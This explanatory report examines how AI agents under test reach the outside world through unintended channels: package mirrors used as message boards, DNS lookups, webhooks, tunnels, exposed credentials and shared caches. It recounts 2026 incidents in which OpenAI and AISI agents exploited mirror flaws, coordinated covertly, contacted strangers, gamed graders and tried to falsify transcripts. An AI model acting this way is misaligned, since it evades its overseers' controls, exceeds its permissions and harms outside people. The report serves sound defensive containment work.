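# Out-of-band communication channels in AI containment: how agents under test reach the outside world

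## What is an out-of-band channel, and what is a sandbox meant to stop?

AI containment means running an AI system inside a restricted computing environment, called a sandbox, so that it can affect people and computers outside only through routes its operators have chosen. Companies and government institutes rely on containment when they test agents for dangerous abilities. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An out-of-band channel is any route that an agent can use to pass information to people, other agents or outside systems, but that its operators did not intend for that purpose. In 2026 several agents under test used such channels, and some reached strangers' computers and inboxes.

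### One small test, and the vocabulary it needs

A laboratory that wants to know whether a new model can break into a badly secured web server usually runs a capture-the-flag exercise. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) describes a minimal version in which one container (a walled-off software compartment) holds the agent, another holds the vulnerable server, and a network link connects them. The server contains a hidden string of text, called the flag. The agent scores if it returns the flag, so a program can mark the attempt by comparing two pieces of text. One attempt by one agent is a run, and a laboratory may do thousands of them. The transcript records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results during a run. AISI has since moved towards cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks with several operating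 systems and defensive monitoring, but the minimal version is enough to explain the terms.

The model itself does not have to run inside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, the test software stays outside and sends commands in when the model asks for them. The sandbox encloses the place where those commands take effect. The toolkit's guidance grades isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine withstands a break-out, and what the sandbox can contact over the network. A sandbox can easily be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, an agent may be unable to break out of a container but still able to send email from inside it.

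A sandbox can have network access. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, a guide for developers, describes a sandbox that allows outbound network access, subject to a policy, but blocks access to the host's files and processes. The general definition in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) likewise includes "bounded" network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

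Egress is traffic that leaves the environment. Although the agent and its target in our capture-the-flag exercise share a private network, the agent may still need egress if it requires a scanning tool that nobody installed. The tool is in a package registry, a public service such as PyPI where programmers publish and download software. The laboratory could put the registry on an allowlist, a list of the only destinations that traffic may reach. Or it could run a package mirror, an internal service that fetches and stores packages so that sandboxes need not contact the public registry. Most of the difficulty comes from trying to meet two requirements at once, and *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agents' code, states both: agents legitimately need things like package registries and documentation servers, and no data may leak to an attacker's machines.

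Before a computer contacts a destination by name, it normally looks up the numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and that lookup may itself travel to outside servers. A webhook is a web address that accepts data from a program and passes it on or stores it, so anything that can make a web request can leave a message there.

Downloading can leak information, because every download starts with a request that the agent writes. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* notes that many of AISI's own tests need outside services that AISI does not control, such as code repositories and documentation sites, and that an agent could put sensitive information into its requests to them.

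A sandbox is meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound activity, contact with prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what a model does on the network, according to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident. When AISI released its toolkit in 2025, it worried mainly that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. A sandbox also protects the validity of the test. Ghanem notes that solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges are effectively online already, because competitors write them up. If an agent fetches the flag from one of those write-ups, the test measures its ability to search the web instead of its ability to solve the challenge.

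### How a channel comes to exist, and who is at the other end

Operators grant some channels on purpose. In the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report*, which concerns events of July 2026, AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. Some agents used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI is right that no agent escaped its sandbox, but escape is the wrong test for an out-of-band channel, because these agents used an authorised connection in an unauthorised way.

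Other channels are open by mistake. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the year's incidents (Siddik, 2026), reports Anthropic's disclosure that a capture-the-flag environment run by another company had live internet access, although the prompt described an offline simulation. The operators believed the environment was isolated.

The sandbox in our example is allowed to contact the package mirror, so if the mirror can contact the internet, the agent has an indirect path out. Even a mirror with no internet connection can serve as a channel if several runs share it and can write to it. In OpenAI's incident, agents left notes for one another on such a service using credentials that OpenAI had supplied, and didn't need to exploit a security hole.

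The agents did need to exploit a flaw to get from the mirror to the public internet. A channel of this last kind exists only once an agent exploits a flaw in the software containing it. The difference matters for repair because a patch closes a flaw, but it does nothing about a shared folder that works as intended or an internet connection that the operators switched on.

These channels also differ in who receives the message, which may be another agent, as on OpenAI's package mirror. Agents can have legitimate reasons to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and messages sent through that tool are in-band. The same messages sent through a package mirror are out-of-band, because the operators did not provide the mirror for conversation and may not be reading it.

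The other end of the channel may instead be an outside machine, such as a webhook, a file store or a server that the agent has learned to control. The agent can store things there and perhaps work from it. The other end may also be a person. This case has the most direct potential for harm because people can be deceived, though they can also get suspicious. In AISI's incident, a human reviewer refused the malicious code that an agent had submitted to a public software project.

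### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem predates AI agents by half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer with confidential data who runs a program, the service, that somebody else owns. The customer can block the service from every file except the ones it needs, but the service can still pass those files to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak is hard to detect because it generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

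Lampson's note sorts the possible leaks into three kinds.

- Legitimate channels are outputs that the arrangement requires. The owner must get a copy of the bill, for instance, and the service could choose the amount so as to carry a message. A prisoner's letter home works the same way if the censor passes a remark about the weather whose meaning the family agreed on beforehand.
- Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read, at once or later. A note behind the office coffee machine is a storage channel.
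- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example is the service's effect on how busy the computer is. Nobody puts lights in a ministry to inform the press, but a reporter across the street can see at midnight that something is going on.

Engineers today often call storage channels "covert" too. In the capture-the-flag exercise, the agent's submitted answer is a legitimate channel, a package mirror it can write to is a storage channel, and the load it puts on a shared processor is a covert channel. OpenAI's message board was a storage channel by this classification, and so were the public notes that one agent in AISI's tests left for others on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

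That is a little surprising, because researchers in the 1970s considered storage channels manageable. Lampson thought the techniques for blocking them "fairly straightforward". According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, and that only covert channels carried an unreasonable penalty. But Lampson warned that the main difficulty is identifying all the kinds of storage a system has. OpenAI provided its mirror as a source of software packages, and the agents' use of it as a noticeboard was unexpected.

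The note also considers total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". He proposed transitivity instead: if a confined program calls a program that is not trusted, that program must be confined too. The rule applies to the indirect path, so a laboratory that confines its agent but lets it call a mirror must also confine the mirror, unless it has good reason to trust the mirror under attack.

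Another rule, masking, has the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This works for bills, because a customer can calculate the correct amount from published prices, but it suits agents poorly. *Sandlock* observes that agents' behaviour is generated and not known in advance, so no tester can list beforehand the requests an agent will need to make.

All of this depends on finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every one in a system of even moderate complexity. Present-day designs assume that every channel has been found. *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's outside effects at the edge of its sandbox, offers guarantees that hold even against a fully adversarial agent, but only if there are no channels besides the ones it checks. This is a reasonable assumption to build on, but the incidents of 2026 largely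 involved environments where something like it was false.

As a fallback for customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson proposed limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that this does not limit the damage, since capable agents could use even a tiny capacity to send whichever fact does the most harm.

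Agent testing differs from Lampson's case in two ways. The owner of Lampson's service was waiting for the data, while an agent under test usually has no one outside to receive it unless it finds someone. Lampson was also concerned only with data getting out, but a tester must control what comes in as well, because a single downloaded answer can spoil the measurement.

### What early writing on AI containment recommended

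In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied the confinement problem to AI and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, hoping only that it "might delay" harm from a superintelligent system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) gave the fullest practical advice of the period in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at a human level.

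They sorted precautions by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Light containment covers firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment adds measures such as independent real-time supervision and specialised hardware. Heavy containment would restrict the system's output to a few yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them, so that it could not compose a persuasive message. They expected the network to be a cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. They doubted that anyone in a competitive field would accept heavy containment, because it would make them fall behind.

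Few staff deal with the system directly, and a laboratory can screen and train them. The guidelines treat messages to untrained staff or "distant third parties" as a greater risk, because these people may not understand the consequences of a harmless-looking action. The maintainers of public software whom an agent approached in AISI's tests were third parties of this kind.

Babcock and colleagues also explained that physically disconnecting a machine from the network is not enough, because it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. They found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation system they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They assumed that a laboratory could disconnect its test machines, and did not anticipate how much ordinary work would come to depend on a connection. By 2026 agents were routinely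 installing packages and reading documentation, and the barriers around them (containers, virtual machines, network rules) were mostly what the guidelines call "light".

### Why the filters are off during these tests

Companies usually release capable models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking requests or actions. Testers often switch these off when measuring dangerous capabilities. If the filter stops the agent in our exercise at its first attempt to attack the server, the laboratory learns that the filter works but not what the model could do without it. OpenAI says it runs such tests without its production classifiers to estimate maximal capability, then uses the result to decide what safeguards a release needs. AISI, an outside tester that developers trust, can have the classifiers disabled for the same purpose and describes the practice as common in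 the field.

Realism is another reason to give agents under test more internet access. AISI wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker, who would have the open internet. So the agents with the fewest restraints on their behaviour may also get the broadest internet access, before anyone knows how capable they are.

With the classifiers off, the only remaining safeguards are the model's training, the instructions in the prompt, and the environment. AISI had not told its agents to limit their internet use or to leave people alone, because it was not clear that earlier models needed such instructions. It now holds that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Siddik goes further and argues that a filter was never containment, because it blocks a moment of behaviour but does not contain an agent that already has a place to run commands.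 On that view, switching the classifiers back on would make these tests safer but not contained, and their security would still depend on which connections the sandbox has.

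## Which ways out do test environments leave open, and why?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how laboratories configure the network around agents under test. The nearest studies measure other things. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running untrusted code on six properties, such as how much of the host machine an escaping program could attack and how quickly security patches arrive, but not on outbound network settings. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, lists one paper in its category for network egress control. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, including their sandboxes, which is informative about commercial products but not about the environments where laboratories test for dangerous abilities.

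Claims about which routes test environments typically leave open rest on disclosed incidents, a few engineering papers and product documentation. The incidents come from environments where something went wrong, so they probably make the average environment look less restricted than it is. Still, the same routes recur, usually because a task needed something from outside.

### An inventory of routes

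| Route | Why operators leave it open | Who can receive a message | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct internet access | Agents download their own tools, and testers want the conditions a human attacker would have | Anyone online | Refuse by default, and make the team justify each exception |
| Package mirrors and registries | Tasks need software that nobody installed beforehand | Other runs on the same mirror, and outsiders if the mirror has a route onward | Read-only access, a separate credential for each run, no onward route |
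| Cached web fetching | Tasks need web pages or documentation | Whoever runs the website, and its visitors if the cache passes on uploads | Central rules on destinations, reading only |
| DNS lookups | Programs look up a name before they connect | Whoever runs the server that answers | A proxy that looks up names only after checking the allowlist |
| Webhooks and paste services | They come with general web access | Whoever holds the address, or the public | An allowlist, and refusal of requests that upload data |
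| Tunnelling services | They come with general web access | Anyone who has the tunnel's public address | An allowlist that the network enforces outside the agent's reach |
| Code and dataset hosts | Agents fetch source code, models and data | Project maintainers, the public, other agents | Rules on the page and type of request as well as the host, no credentials for writing |
| Email and messaging tools | Some tasks involve correspondence, and web versions come with internet access | Real people | The same egress rules as for the web, and human approval before sending |
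| Logs and caches that others read | Operators need records, and a cache saves repeated downloads | Other agents, automated graders, staff | Separate storage for each run, and readers that treat the contents as untrusted |

A sandbox with general web access can reach webhooks, paste services (sites where anyone can post text for others to read) and tunnels, because these are ordinary websites. Operators rarely decide to allow them, but opening the internet for a single scanning tool makes them all reachable.

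An agent without an email program can still contact people through a website that sends things to them. In AISI's July tests, one agent contacted strangers through an online file-transfer service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends applying the same egress controls to web browsing, email, messaging platforms and shell commands, but found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

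Direct internet access is the widest route out, and AISI's tests are the clearest case of operators leaving it open on purpose. These tests were an exception, since AISI uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. It now expects its teams to justify internet access instead of having it by default.

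Direct access can also be open when operators believe they have closed it. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, reports a live check of six sandboxes labeled "egress-denied", all of which reached the internet. Only a patched version of the software that creates the sandboxes installed the block, so sandboxes created without the patch had the label but no block. The service no longer accepts the label unconditionally.

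Testing the sandbox before the agent starts is an easy way to catch this sort of error. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents working under security restrictions, does this with a set of checks inside each sandbox. If a required check fails, the software discards the attempt and builds a new sandbox, so that a misconfiguration isn't mistaken for something the agent did.

### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

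The fullest public description of such an environment is in OpenAI's technical report on the July incident. OpenAI used one system for both training and testing. Each run got its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set the network boundary separately from the container, so two runs with identical tools could have quite different access to the outside.

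Two services stood between the containers and the internet. One was a package mirror, an internally hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI wanted it to let agents install packages more reliably and with less direct contact with outside servers. The other service, WebCache, was optional. Workloads that included it gave agents access to web content under rules that OpenAI enforced centrally.

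Those rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI intended some workloads to have no internet or tools, while others needed a limited browser or package access. In a training run on 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet from Google Drive links that it could not open. In a training run for another experiment on 13 May, an agent was missing a protein database file, but that experiment included WebCache, so the agent searched the public web for the file.

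Agents could use WebCache to write to an outside site as well as to read. On 26 May they used it to send write requests to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, with access tokens that other users had exposed in public. They created a repository there and set up a small relay application. The first of those writes is the earliest file that OpenAI can confirm its agents put on an outside platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, so a separate route had opened weeks earlier through a different service. In its July response, OpenAI deleted the private links between the containers and WebCache. High-risk workloads may now use only a cached service for specific workflows, and other research workloads need case-by-case approval, including for live fetching.

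The remaining weak point was the package mirror's credential, which many workloads shared by design. Sharing is convenient when thousands of short-lived containers need the same packages, but it means the credential in a request doesn't identify the run that sent it. OpenAI had named poor attribution of agents' network actions as a risk these controls should address, so the shared credential worked against the rest of the design. It was also all that agents needed to exchange messages through the mirror. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July and took Artifactory out of the environment altogether later that month.

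OpenAI's arrangement was not unusual. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents to do long software tasks, describes sandboxes that block direct outbound traffic by default, leaving only a link back to the training system and a package proxy reachable. The proxy requires authentication and serves only the sandbox workload. This makes the setup stricter than OpenAI's, but containment still depends on the proxy having no onward route that an agent can use.

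### How wide "packages only" is

A sandbox restricted to software packages can still reach many domains. *Permission Denied* has a "high" security policy that allows 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* contains a preset allowlist, "Common dependencies", for its coding agent Codex. As of May 2026, its roughly 70 entries included github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com, as well as package registries such as PyPI.

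An allowlist entry for a whole domain lets an agent reach everything anyone hosts there. GitHub holds the packages an agent needs, but also bug reports, comment threads and strangers' projects, and an agent with an account can write to them. Anthropic was already warning users in October 2025 about the risks of allowing broad domains like github.com. The warning is sensible but hard to act on, because so much software comes from GitHub.

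Agents can also find answers on code hosts. *Arctic-SWE* reports that Jain at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited 731 attempts by agents at programming tasks. Many such tasks are real bugs in public software, so the fix is already public. A model acting as judge attributed 57% of the cheating to agents finding the accepted fix on the public web and reproducing it, and 9% to agents recovering the fix from the project history that came with the task. Cursor then closed both routes by giving agents a fresh copy of each project without its history and using a proxy that allowed access only to package registries. One frontier model's score on the SWE-bench Pro test fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

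Those figures combine two repairs, so they don't isolate the effect of the network. They still give laboratories a self-interested reason, apart from safety, to restrict code hosts, because the two models scored about 14 and 21 points higher with both routes open.

A proxy can filter requests by more than the host name. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of an AI model, reports disabling network access where possible, with exceptions for tasks that need published packages or pre-trained models. The proxy decrypts each request and checks it against an ordered list of rules on the host, the path (the part of the address after the host) and the method (whether the request reads or writes). It refuses any request that no rule or registry preset allows. In the machine-learning tasks, agents can download packages from PyPI and models from Hugging Face, but not Hugging Face datasets.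 Blocking datasets probably matters more than it seems, because published datasets are an obvious place for test answers to appear.

Preparing or grading a task may require broader access than the agent should have. In *Avalon-M1*, a sandbox can therefore start under one policy and switch to a tighter one before the agent's first command. The switch counts as complete only once the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy. Otherwise, a connection opened during setup could stay open after the new policy forbids it.

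### What coding agents ship with

Commercial coding agents are relevant here because testers often build on them and because their defaults show what vendors consider a tolerable starting point. The three covered here are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. For two of them, the defaults differ between the user's own machine and the vendor's cloud. Anthropic calls its default access level in the cloud "Trusted". The defaults in 2026 are as follows.

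| Product | Outbound access by default | How a user can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own machine | The sandbox is off. Once on, it starts with an empty list of allowed domains | Approve domains when asked, or list them in advance |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries and other domains on a standard list | Choose another access level |
| Codex, own machine | None, in the default mode | Change one setting |
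| Codex, cloud | Full internet during setup, then none once the agent starts | Turn on access, with an optional allowlist and limits on the type of request |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | A firewall with a recommended allowlist, plus the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub | Add entries, or turn the firewall off |

Codex has the tightest defaults of the three. *Harness Engineering* calls its sandboxing the most serious investment among the eleven agents it compares, and rates Claude Code's lower, partly because users must opt in. OpenAI lets users who turn on cloud access for Codex limit it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything. This blocks ordinary uploads to a paste service or webhook, but an agent can still put information into the address of a page it requests, which is the leak through downloading that AISI was worried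 about.

The table makes all these products look a little more secure than they are, because a default covers only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start. Its web-fetching and search tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Similarly, GitHub's firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to MCP servers or to the steps that prepare the environment. A helper program with its own connection therefore gives an agent an indirect way out that neither vendor's domain list restricts.

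Some protections can also lapse unnoticed, and a laboratory that uses Claude Code with its default settings could easily be wrong to assume that the sandbox is on. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. By default it does the same on other systems if a required component is missing, although an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside, and depending on the user's settings, that retry may not need new approval.

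GitHub acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may bypass its firewall and that users should not consider it "a comprehensive security solution". According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation can impose one firewall policy on all its code repositories, but by default the choice is made separately for each repository.

These choices are reasonable for a product whose main risk is that a malicious web page might trick the agent into leaking a customer's code. Testers who turn the cyber classifiers off have a harder problem, because they deliberately give an agent that is good at hacking time to look for weaknesses in its containment.

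### Name lookups

DNS stays open in designs that close nearly everything else. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets out a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. The design first blocks all traffic in both directions, then lets agents reach the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to their tools, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the one that provides the model. The list has to identify hosts by name because their numerical addresses change, so the environment relies on DNS to look those addresses up.

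A DNS lookup can leave the test environment even if no connection follows it. If the sandbox can look up any name, its lookups can reach outside servers while the firewall refuses every connection. An allowlist of connections therefore doesn't close this gap. An operator who tests the sandbox by trying to open a web page will see a refusal and may wrongly conclude that the sandbox is offline.

The fix is to move DNS lookups out of the sandbox to something the operator trusts. Claude Code's sandbox works this way once a user turns it on. Commands inside it have no direct route to the network, and the kind of traffic that ordinary DNS lookups use cannot leave at all. A command instead sends the name to a proxy outside the sandbox, which looks it up only after the name passes the allowlist. Anthropic also made the proxy refuse connections when the name resolves only to local addresses, such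 as the one that serves a cloud machine's metadata. If there is an upstream corporate proxy, that proxy does the lookup and Claude Code skips the local-address check.

*Arctic-SWE* also warns that an agent can bypass a proxy if the network allows traffic that does not go through it. Programs usually find their proxy through a setting in their environment, which the agent can see and remove. *Permission Denied* prevents the bypass with a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's account that does not go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts.

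### What an agent can find out from inside

An agent has to find a route out before it can use one. On 20 April 2026, AISI published an experiment on how much a sandboxed agent can discover. Its researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At the start, they blocked all external network access except through internal proxies that let the agent reach language models.

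The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's DNS settings. It identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version strings, and worked out from its own configuration files how AISI routed and authenticated requests to the models. One request to a model service returned the names of over a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate chronology of AISI's research.

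These were ordinary labels that engineers put on systems to help other engineers find their way around, and nobody had intended them as a message. Each was reachable through a setting or service that the sandbox could not work without.

AISI, a government laboratory, was looking for weaknesses in its sandbox and tried to harden it after each round, but OpenClaw kept recovering the same information by other means. When the researchers added a proxy layer to hide their internal addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to external services and read AISI's name from the certificates. *Arctic-SWE* warns about this weakness.

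The experiment measured what an agent can find when told to look, so it doesn't show how often agents look unprompted. AISI was concerned that an agent might spot ways to send information out, and that an agent that recognises a test may behave differently, perhaps by underperforming on purpose. Removing every label may not help with the second concern, because an unnaturally empty environment is also a clue that the agent is being tested.

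### Webhooks, paste services and tunnels

The public evidence on these services comes from two incidents, and in both the agents already had some form of internet access. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents got out through the package mirror, and one of them took control of a cyber-exercise application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running without any login. Modal's own platform was not compromised. According to OpenAI, the agents then used the customer's container to query outside services with credentials that others had exposed, and passed some requests through temporary tunnels. They also used it to send back results through webhooks and public paste sites, or to post them on Hugging Face.

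OpenAI's network rules covered only its own sandboxes. The last leg of those messages started from a third party's machine, so a ban on webhooks inside OpenAI's network would not have blocked it. OpenAI needed to block the first hop, at the mirror. Its revised policy accordingly uses technical controls to deny high-risk workloads "direct or transitive" internet access, which is close to Lampson's rule that anything a confined program can call must also be confined.

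The UK tests involved no such detour because the agents already had internet access. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the part OpenAI's model played in them. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Their prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs and attributed two of them, both from the same run, to GPT-5.6 Sol.

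In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that an agent built on another company's model had left in public. It used the token to check whether a machine in the simulated network was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service. It also tried to bypass account-recovery steps and request limits, and it registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnelling providers.

In the second case, the agent ran a DNS server inside its test environment and used a public tunnelling service to make the server reachable from the internet. The server held attack code intended for software on the test range. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The infrastructure was shut down when the evaluation ended.

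GPT-5.6 Sol went out onto the internet to try to get into the practice network from outside, not to send anyone a message. A tester who thinks of egress only as data leaving might miss this, since very little data left. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. But the prompt hadn't ruled them out, and nothing in the network stopped them. An allowlist limited to the tool downloads AISI had in mind would have blocked the DNS and tunnelling providers, even if nobody had anticipated how an agent might use them.

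AISI noticed the wider activity on 28 July through unusual data transfers, and stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Stopping an evaluation closes a tunnel, but only until someone restarts the evaluation with the same settings.

### Logs and caches that somebody reads

An agent that can write to a log or a cache can use it to send messages to anyone or anything that reads it, whether that is another agent, a grading program or a member of staff.

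Agents at OpenAI could detect one another through Artifactory, the package mirror they shared. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July incident on OpenAI's premises for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents noticed others at work before any deliberate communication began, because the shared cache showed which packages the others were fetching. Artifactory was not designed to hide its users' activity from one another. Agents could also write to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, so OpenAI could not have prevented this by withholding some extra privilege.

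OpenAI saw a similar progression when it reviewed its training runs. Agents would first write notes into shared infrastructure, either as external memory or to test how a system behaved. Other agents found the notes, and some concluded that they were not alone and could use the service to collaborate, which could happen even if the first agent had not meant to send a message. As an early mitigation, OpenAI restricted the kinds of request that agents could make to the mirror. Separate storage for each run would address the cause by preventing agents from reading notes left in other runs.

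Grading programs also leave a way out, because they have to read the agent's output. A language model acting as grader can respond to text in that output as though it were an instruction. OpenAI found that its models sometimes printed output aimed at automated graders in this way, and some agents went further and tried to falsify their transcripts. Operators cannot close this route, because they need it to score the test, but they can make sure the grader treats the agent's text as evidence to examine.

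Network guards can also keep other sandboxes away from the grader. In an earlier version of the service that *Sandman* describes, the engineers had blocked some outbound traffic but did not authenticate incoming connections to the sandboxes. A live check showed that an unrelated sandbox could run commands inside ones that supposedly had network protection. An agent with the same access to a grading sandbox could have altered the files there and so changed its own reward. The service now requires a separate token for each sandbox and accepts commands only from the training system and the host machine. Together, the two network guards lengthened the typical time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a delay that adds up across many thousands of sandboxes but is not large.

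Human readers are the hardest channel to close, because operators keep logs for people to read. In Lampson's terms, a transcript is a legitimate channel. Nobody would want to close it, so the most an operator can do is keep the agent from editing the record and remember that the agent wrote the contents.

Stored material also outlasts the run that left it. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents built on a different internal OpenAI model found signing-key material and working code that earlier agents had left in parts of the mirror's cache anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access to the mirror. GPT-5.6 Sol's borrowed GitHub token is a smaller example, with the leftovers on a public website instead of an internal server. Clearing the shared cache between OpenAI's runs would have removed the key material and code. Patching the flaw that first exposed the key would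 not have been enough, because the stolen key still worked.

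## How did a package repository become a message board and a route to the internet?

OpenAI's package mirror, Artifactory, kept a copy of whatever it fetched for one agent and gave that copy to the next agent that requested it. This ordinary design largely caused the mirror's problems in 2026. An agent that is allowed to install packages can leave messages for others to read, because the mirror keeps traces of agents' requests. An agent that can influence what the mirror fetches from outside also has an indirect path to the internet.

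OpenAI's agents used the package repository as both a message board and a route to the internet for months before the company understood what was happening. Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, described the episode at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that the agents' cooperation began long before the attack on Hugging Face.

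### The first board, April to July

The earliest file OpenAI knows its agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the spreadsheet full of unreachable Google Drive links tried to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the mirror.

On 12 May another agent, whose task depended on the missing protein database file, reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have a copy. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the mirror found notes like this and began to add their own. The credential that OpenAI had given them all for downloading packages also let them do this.

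Accounts of these first days differ. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the model that discovered it could write to the mirror also left the first note about it, soon after testing began on 7 May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the video of the talk, attributes the first note to a different agent a few days later. OpenAI's technical report supports Willison's account, and it is probably right because it came out three weeks after the talk and gives times to the minute. The April file means that agents were already writing to the mirror before the May tests began.

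On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw that let them use Artifactory to fetch content from the internet. Other agents, in an unrelated workload, got out through WebCache the same day. OpenAI says the agents that used Artifactory relied partly on information from the message board, so the board helped open the route to the internet. The first clear evidence of agents explicitly teaching each other the method on the board dates from 26 June.

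By then OpenAI was training a new model. According to Willison's timeline, the company started work on 11 June on this "highly persistent" research model, which had access to Artifactory and to whatever earlier agents had written there. The model later did most of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Also on 26 June, agents found a flaw that gave the ordinary shared credential administrator rights. They created administrator accounts for themselves and were soon running their own commands on the mirror. OpenAI shared the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained this access, at the request of the METR and Redwood investigators. In it, Wijk and colleagues saw the agent discover a message board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

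OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this in May and June but had not stopped it. They intervened after the volume of the agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Responders then found the unauthorised account and took the mirror offline. By 6 July they had started a new instance with an empty cache and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber tests resumed the next day.

OpenAI's repair was reasonable but incomplete. It removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. But many agents still shared one store, which was still connected to the internet.

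### Two days later

Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, before the agents had a new message board, one of them used a previously unknown flaw to load a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

The new board appeared later that day. Agents had previously left messages inside files, but now they put them in folder names, which can hold a sentence. Artifactory created folders without requiring a credential, so removing the shared credential did not stop the messages.

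OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the start of the main board at about 23:00. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a message. The agent that started the main board had found out seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had been making test entries since.

That agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It was taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same mirror, so it posted a request for ideas. It did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier.

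Agents therefore came up with the idea at least twice in one day, on a mirror from which OpenAI had erased all the old messages. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the first board and the first internet route were available. Erasing the messages could not remove anything the model had learned from using the board.

Newcomers understood the board immediately. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments, about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the persistent research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

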